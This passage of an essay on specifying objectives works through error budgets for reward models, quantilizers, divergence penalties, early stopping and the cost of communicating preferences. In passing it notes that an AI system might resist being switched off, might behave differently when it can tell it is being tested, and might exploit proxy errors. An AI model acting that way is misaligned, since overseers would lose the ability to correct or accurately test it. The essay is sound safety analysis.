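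In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats survival and the quality of the future as separate problems. He thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century through extinction or an AI takeover, but he expects a surviving future to achieve less than 10 percent of the best possible value. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing all risk of such a loss would gain 2 percent of the best possible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. If a surviving future were instead worth half of the best, the gains would be 10 and 40 percent, and improving the future would gain only 4 times as much as securing it.

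## How accurate must an objective be for a given use?

Arguments about the fragility of human value mostly concern a system with unlimited power that nobody can correct. Most people who specify an objective are in a more ordinary position. Their options are limited, the optimization stops somewhere, and they need to know whether the objective is already good enough. They can work backwards from the loss they are prepared to accept:

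1. List the options the system can reach, including bad ones that nobody expects it to choose.
2. Name the errors the objective might contain, such as wrong weights, a rewarded feature with no value, noise, a missing attribute or unreliable scores on unfamiliar outputs.
3. Choose a tolerable loss in units that matter, such as money or injuries, and decide what to measure it from.
4. Estimate the optimization pressure, especially how much more common it could make rare outputs.
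5. Calculate the largest error that keeps the loss within the limit. If nobody can achieve or check that accuracy, reduce the pressure or remove some of the options.

The easiest case is one where someone can check the score of every option. The loss is at most twice the largest error, so to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, every score must be within 0.05 of the truth. A renter with ten flats on her list could check them all, but a developer can't check every answer a language model might give.

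Decision analysts have long taken a practical view of their models. Smith and von Winterfeldt note that a model built to help a firm choose a research project would probably leave out some uncertainties and take shortcuts. People judge such a model by whether it helps them decide.

### What is it worth to know a weight?

Before paying for a more accurate objective, a chooser can calculate the most that the extra accuracy could be worth. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average value of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average value of the best choice without it. If $V(a,w)$ is the value of option $a$ when the true weight is $w$, it equals

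$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_a V(a,w)\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(a,w)\big]$$

Suppose the weight on $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, with the rest on $y$, and consider the line and quarter-circle frontiers from earlier. On the line, a chooser who knows only this should take (1, 0), which is worth 0.6 on average. If she learned the weight, she would switch to (0, 1) whenever it was below 0.5. She would switch a quarter of the time and gain an average of 0.1 when she did, so the information is worth 0.025, or about 4 percent of 0.6. On the quarter circle, she would adjust her choice a little for every weight, and the information is worth about 0.017, or 2.4 percent of her average value without it.

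She may not need the exact weight. The table shows what she would gain from learning less.

| What she learns about the weight | Gain on the line | Gain on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Whether it is above or below 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Whether it is above or below 0.6 | 0 | 0.013 |

On the line, the first question captures all the value because she switches only at 0.5. The second is useless there because if the weight is below 0.6, it averages 0.5, so the two ends are equally good and she has no reason to change her mind. On the quarter circle, the second question is better, since it splits the range evenly. The options therefore determine both how much accuracy is worth and which question to ask.

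These gains grow with the stakes and the number of decisions. If one unit of value is worth £10,000 and the same weight applies to 200 decisions, knowing the weight exactly is worth £50,000 on the line. A study that costs more than that can't pay for itself, and an imperfect study is worth less than £50,000. Narrowing the range reduces the value of further work. Once she knows that the weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, knowing it exactly is worth nothing on the line and about 0.004 on the quarter circle.

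The average gain is 4 percent, but the possible loss is much larger. Three-quarters of the time she loses nothing, but if the true weight is 0.4, taking (1, 0) gives her 0.4 when she could have had 0.6, a loss of 33 percent. A company that makes many such choices, each with its own weight, can plan around the average, but someone who chooses once and couldn't recover from losing a third should give more thought to the worst case.

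Neth's ideal proxy loss is also an upper bound on the value of knowing the true objective, but calculating it requires already knowing that objective. Averaging over the possible objectives avoids this problem but requires a probability for each one. An attribute nobody has thought of has no probability, so the calculation assigns no value to looking for it. The method therefore suits uncertain weights much better than missing attributes.

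### Asking only until one option wins

A chooser can also stop refining the weights once more precision wouldn't change her choice. *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) describes ARIADNE, a program that works this way. Users can give ranges instead of exact numbers, such as a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 or a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, or say only that one attribute matters more than another. The program uses linear programming, which finds the highest and lowest values of a weighted sum within given limits, to work out which options beat others under every permitted combination of values. The user then picks an option or narrows the ranges.

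The renter's choice between two flats shows how little she may need to know. The first scored 8 for rent, 5 for commute and 6 for quiet, and the second scored 6, 9 and 4. Write $c$ for the weight on the commute. The first flat gains two points on both rent and quiet and loses four on the commute, so its lead is

$$2(1-c)-4c=2-6c$$

This flat wins whenever the commute's weight, $c$, is less than a third of the total, however she divides the rest between rent and quiet. If she says that $c$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, either flat could still win, but she now only has to decide whether $c$ is below a third. Once she is sure that $c$ is at most 0.3, she can choose this flat.

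She could stop even sooner if she has decided how large a loss she can tolerate. With $c$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, she can lose at most 0.4 points by taking the first flat. If she can tolerate losing half a point, her original range is accurate enough.

ARIADNE can also work backwards from a user's overall ranking of a few options to the weights consistent with it. Sage and White report that very few rankings are enough to produce useful ranges of weights, but that with many rankings the calculation becomes more cumbersome than ordinary regression. Reward models also learn from comparisons of whole outputs, but the usual fitting method returns a single set of scores, not the range of scores that would fit the comparisons about as well.

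Stopping early works only for the options already listed. Suppose a third flat appears, scoring 10 for rent, 3 for commute and 5 for quiet. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it beats the first flat by 0.2 points. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it loses by 0.1. The division between rent and quiet now matters, although she had no reason to settle it before. An AI system that keeps generating new options can keep making unsettled weights matter in this way.

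### An error budget for a reward model

When nobody can check every option, the budget has to rest on average error. The bound derived earlier says that the gap between the value a proxy promises and the value a system delivers is at most the root-mean-square error times a multiplier that depends on optimization pressure. For best-of-n, the multiplier is $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$. If $G$ is the largest acceptable gap, the proxy's root-mean-square error must therefore satisfy

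$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{G\sqrt{2n-1}}{n}$$

The table applies this to a scale from 0 to 1 with an acceptable gap of 0.5. For comparison, the last column shows the largest standard deviation the errors could have if they averaged zero and had tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

| Outputs drawn | Error allowed with no assumption about tails | Error allowed with normal-type tails |
|---|---|---|
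| 10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

A gap of half the scale is a very lenient target. Reducing it to 0.05 makes every figure in the table ten times smaller, so without the assumption about tails, best-of-10,000 would need an error below 0.0007.

Confirming that the error is this small takes many human judgements. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except that it sometimes gives a worthless output full marks. A root-mean-square error of 0.07 then means that it makes this mistake on about one in 200 outputs. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher, a developer needs people to judge about 600 randomly chosen outputs and find no such mistake. For an error of 0.007, the rate is one in 20,000, and the developer needs about 60,000 outputs. The judges would also have to make mistakes less often than the reward model.

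Drawing fewer outputs may be easier than improving the reward model. By the formula in *From Curiosity to Caution* for normally distributed true values, going from 100 outputs to 10,000 raises the most that any selection method can gain by only 53 percent, but it cuts the allowable error to a tenth.

A similar calculation works for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1, the ideal solution makes no output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was before training, so the multiplier is at most the square root of that, $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the multiplier is at most 2.7, and an error of 0.18 keeps the gap below 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier could be as high as 148, and the error would have to be below 0.0034 to guarantee the same limit.

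A better selection method relaxes these demands only up to a point. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, there are cases in which the loss is at least

$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error and $C$, the coverage measure from earlier, is at least 16. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer once in 100 tries, so that $C$ is 100. Then nobody can guarantee a loss below 0.1 with an error above 0.04, however cleverly they choose among the outputs. If a better base model gave a correct answer once in 25 tries, the limit would rise to 0.08. Improving the base model can thus do as much good as halving the reward model's error.

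An accuracy requirement for a reward model or an automated grader has to specify the measure of error, the outputs it covers, how much optimization will be applied, and how much loss is acceptable. "Ninety percent accurate on a test set" leaves out the last two.

### When the budget is too strict, and when it is no help

The limits that assume nothing about tails are often much stricter than necessary, because they allow for errors in the worst possible place. Huang and colleagues say that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. A developer with good evidence that the errors have light tails can use the last column instead, but that evidence has to cover the highest-scoring outputs as well as an ordinary sample.

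Average error can't establish safety if optimization is unlimited, because the multiplier is then unlimited too, as with the thin spike described earlier. The average also leaves out actions that the base system never takes, so an agent that discovers a new way to move money or control a machine may be relying on scores that nobody has checked.

Irreversible decisions also require many trials to test. Suppose an autonomous system will make 10,000 decisions, any one of which could cause a disaster, and people will accept a total risk of 1 percent. The chance of disaster per decision can then be at most about one in a million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about three million independent trials without a disaster, under the same conditions and optimization pressure as in real use. The system might also behave differently if it could tell that it was being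 tested.

In these cases, people need either a bound on the objective's worst error or a limit on what the system can do, because better average accuracy is not enough. Bounding the worst error requires knowing something about the objective's structure.

### Choosing at random from the best options

One way to limit optimization is to not require the highest-scoring option. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that ranks possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share $q$ of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system instructed to make money on the stock market. The system might crash the market because its objective doesn't penalize that.

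A quantilizer protects against harms that the proxy leaves out. It can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as probable as before, because the actions it keeps had a total probability of $q$ and now have a total of 1. Let $p(a)$ be an action's base probability, $Q(a)$ its new probability and $c(a)$ its harm, which is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac1q\times\text{expected harm under the base distribution}$$

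If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 percent causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. This guarantee holds however wrong the proxy is, because the proof doesn't depend on the proxy's accuracy.

It also shows how to choose $q$. To keep disasters below one in 100,000, the designer needs a $q$ of at least 10 percent, but a larger $q$ reduces the benefit. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true value, the top 1 percent by proxy score have an average true value of 2.40 standard deviations, and the top 10 percent only 1.58.

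Best-of-n has a similar property, because it can't make an output more than $n$ times as probable. Best-of-100 and a 1 percent quantilizer therefore have the same limit on expected harm, but the quantilizer gets a slightly higher average proxy score, at 2.67 standard deviations compared with 2.51.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being reasonably safe. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make. If everything the reward omits is harmful, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result. The case is weaker if the reward also omits benefits. Suppose ordinary actions cause, on average, ten units of harm and ten units of benefit that the reward omits. A 10 percent quantilizer might raise that harm to 100 units and lose all the benefit.

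Harm is harder to limit over long sequences of actions. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action, quantilizing every action separately keeps the same limit. But if only a particular combination is harmful, the increases in probability multiply, so ten choices at 10 percent could make that combination ten billion times as probable. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a safe distribution of whole plans to sample from.

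*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero if few states are corrupt. Suppose the rewards of 990 honest states are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ten worthless states appear to be worth 1. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward will probably get nothing. One that picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 gets about 0.86 on average.

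The paper shows that two other common ways of randomizing the choice have weaker guarantees. One chooses states with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward, and the other usually chooses the best state but occasionally picks one at random. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, which may be acceptable in a simulation but not if some of the states are disasters.

### Limiting how far behaviour moves

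A penalty on $\chi^2$ divergence works on the same principle but allows a more gradual preference for better options. It also makes the guarantee depend on the proxy's quality. With both proxy and true value measured in standard deviations from the base average, the formula from earlier guarantees an improvement as long as

$$\chi\;<\;\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\times\text{gain in proxy score}$$

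where $\rho$ is their correlation over the base distribution. If the proxy score rises by 2, a correlation of 0.9 permits a $\chi^2$ of up to 17, and a correlation of 0.99 permits up to 197. Better accuracy thus buys room for more optimization.

For a system that acts over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* argues for limiting changes in how often the system visits each state and takes each action there. Limiting only changes in the action probabilities at each step can miss changes that build up over time. Suppose a robot turns right with probability 0.5 at each junction, and training raises this to 0.6. The change at each step is small, but a path of 20 right turns in a row becomes 38 times as likely.

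In a complicated environment, the designer can't calculate these visiting frequencies directly. *Correlated Proxies* estimates the divergence with a second neural network trained to tell the two systems' behaviour apart. In every environment tested, including environments from Pan and colleagues' study, limiting visiting frequencies gave better true performance than limiting action probabilities. A $\chi^2$ penalty often gave a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength. However, the second network's errors can distort the limit.

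A more drastic restriction is to reward actions directly and ignore their results. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that judge outcomes consequentialist and those that judge actions deontological. Training a system to imitate people uses a deontological objective. Rewarding actions removes the incentive to find an extreme route to a good score, but it also limits the system to actions that people know how to judge. For example, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could reward a system for finding a cure, but couldn't reward each correct step towards it.

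### Stopping early and correcting later

People can limit how hard they optimize a proxy by stopping early. They watch the results and stop when true value begins to fall. This takes less knowledge than writing down the true objective, since they only have to tell whether the results are getting better or worse.

Neth thinks that optimizing a proxy and stopping at the first sign of trouble is a plausible approach for both public policy and AI, but he doubts that people can always apply it. True value may depend on things they can't measure, and the damage may appear only after a delay. They may also blame the proxy for a decline that has another cause, or miss the harm it does because something else is improving. Even if they notice the problem, laws or institutions may keep the optimization going, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Stopping in time doesn't guarantee an improvement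 either, since true value may fall from the start.

A flat maximum makes some of these difficulties less serious. Suppose people rate outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. A developer needs about 7,200 ratings of each of two versions of a system to detect a fall of 0.01 in the average rating with reasonable confidence. For a fall of 0.1, about 72 are enough. Small declines are hard to detect, but missing one does little harm. The danger is a decline that is sudden, as in the traffic simulation, or that can't be undone.

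The same idea applies to correcting a system already in use. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could give feedback as they watch the system act, and that the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. The total loss then depends on how fast losses build up and how long correction takes. An assistant that works 3 percent less well for two weeks loses about 0.1 percent of a year's value, but if it deletes the only copy of an archive in the first minute, correcting it two weeks later won't restore the archive.

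Correcting failures one at a time also has limits. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually fix a failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### Using several reward models, or admitting uncertainty

A developer can also score each output with several reward models and accept it only if every score is high enough. If three models each overrate a certain kind of output 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate it once in a million times. But if the models were trained on judgments from people who all overlooked the same problem, they may all make the same mistake. Neth makes this objection to sets of proxies in general, since they can still miss anything that nobody can measure. Requiring agreement can also reject good outputs that are unlike one model's training data.

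Disagreement between models is a useful warning only if it is larger where the models are wrong. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe two qualities that researchers look for in experts' probabilities, and both apply here. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often events happen. *Resolution* means that the expert gives different probabilities to different cases. A set of reward models that assigned a 5 percent chance of error to every output might be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which outputs to check.

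A system that treats its objective as uncertain can have a reason to ask before acting. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, describes an earlier result that a rational robot will leave its off switch working and wait for a person's decision only if it is uncertain about what people want and treats the person's choice as evidence of what they want.

The benefit of asking a person before acting is the value of the information they provide. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking someone who knows the answer, and acting only if they approve, is worth 6 on average, so the answer adds 4. If the person is wrong 40 percent of the time, asking is worth only 2, the same as acting without asking. A system that is certain of a wrong objective assigns no value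 to asking, even though it needs correction most. Frequent questions also take up people's time, so this approach best suits rare, important decisions.

### How much would people have to specify?

All these alternatives would matter less if people could state what they want in enough detail. Nayebi studies how long that would take by treating alignment as a conversation in which $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each of a task's possible states, of which there are at most $D$. The agents succeed when their expected values for every objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$.

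Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement in a number of messages at most proportional to

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

For one person, one AI system and one objective, this reduces to $D+1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the second term is 160,000. $D$ depends on how complicated the task is. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a state, $D$ is about a million. With 40 such facts, it is about a trillion, far more than the second term. Limited computing power and unclear messages make the problem much harder.

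The dependence on $D$ arises because the agents can start with different beliefs. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents who start with the same beliefs need a number of messages proportional to only $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, however many states there are. That would be 8,000 in the example. Nayebi considers shared starting beliefs unrealistic for people and AI systems, and unlikely even between two people.

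A later version of the work, accepted for AAAI 2026, proves that in the worst case, any method of communication requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles this quantity, and so does doubling the number of objectives. By this measure, the communication required grows much faster with the number of objectives than with precision. That fits the older finding that listing the right attributes matters more than weighting them exactly.

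The enormous figures for $D$ describe objectives with no useful pattern, where knowing the value of one state barely helps predict the value of another. Human preferences usually have some structure. If an objective were a weighted sum of 20 known attributes, specifying all the weights to the nearest percentage point would take only about 133 bits. It would be harder to know that a weighted sum was the right form and that no attribute was missing.

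Agreement in this sense also doesn't guarantee safety. The agents may disagree completely in a share $\delta$ of cases, and a powerful optimizer could seek those cases out. They can also all agree and be wrong. Nayebi advises looking for ways around the explosion in the number of states, for instance by narrowing the task. A coding assistant needs criteria for whether code is correct and safe to run, but it doesn't need an answer to every moral question.

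### Three uses compared

The table applies the procedure to a renter choosing a flat on a short lease, a general assistant trained heavily against a reward model, and an autonomous system that controls part of an electricity grid. The numbers are illustrative values on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated with the formulas above.

| | Reversible, low-stakes choice | Heavily trained assistant | Autonomous system making irreversible decisions |
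|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A short list that a person can inspect | Any text the model can produce | Any sequence of actions within its reach |
| Most important errors | Wrong weights | Rewarded features with no value, and unreliable scores on unfamiliar outputs | Missing attributes, and rare errors about disastrous outcomes |
| Optimization pressure | Low | High, for example a KL penalty with β at 0.1 | Potentially unlimited |
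| Tolerable loss | 0.1 on one choice | An average gap of 0.05 between promised and delivered value | A 1 percent chance of disaster over 10,000 decisions |
| Accuracy needed | Every score within 0.05, or weights precise enough that one option wins | Root-mean-square error below about 0.0003 in the worst case, but much less strict if the errors have light tails | A limit on the error for every reachable action; average error is not enough |
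| How to check it | Inspect the options and vary the weights | Have people judge new outputs throughout training, especially the highest-scoring ones | About three million disaster-free trials per the calculation above, or a proof that disastrous actions are out of reach |
| If the accuracy is out of reach | Choose anyway and move later | Reduce the pressure, stop earlier, or collect new judgements and retrain | Remove dangerous actions, require human approval, or don't deploy the system |
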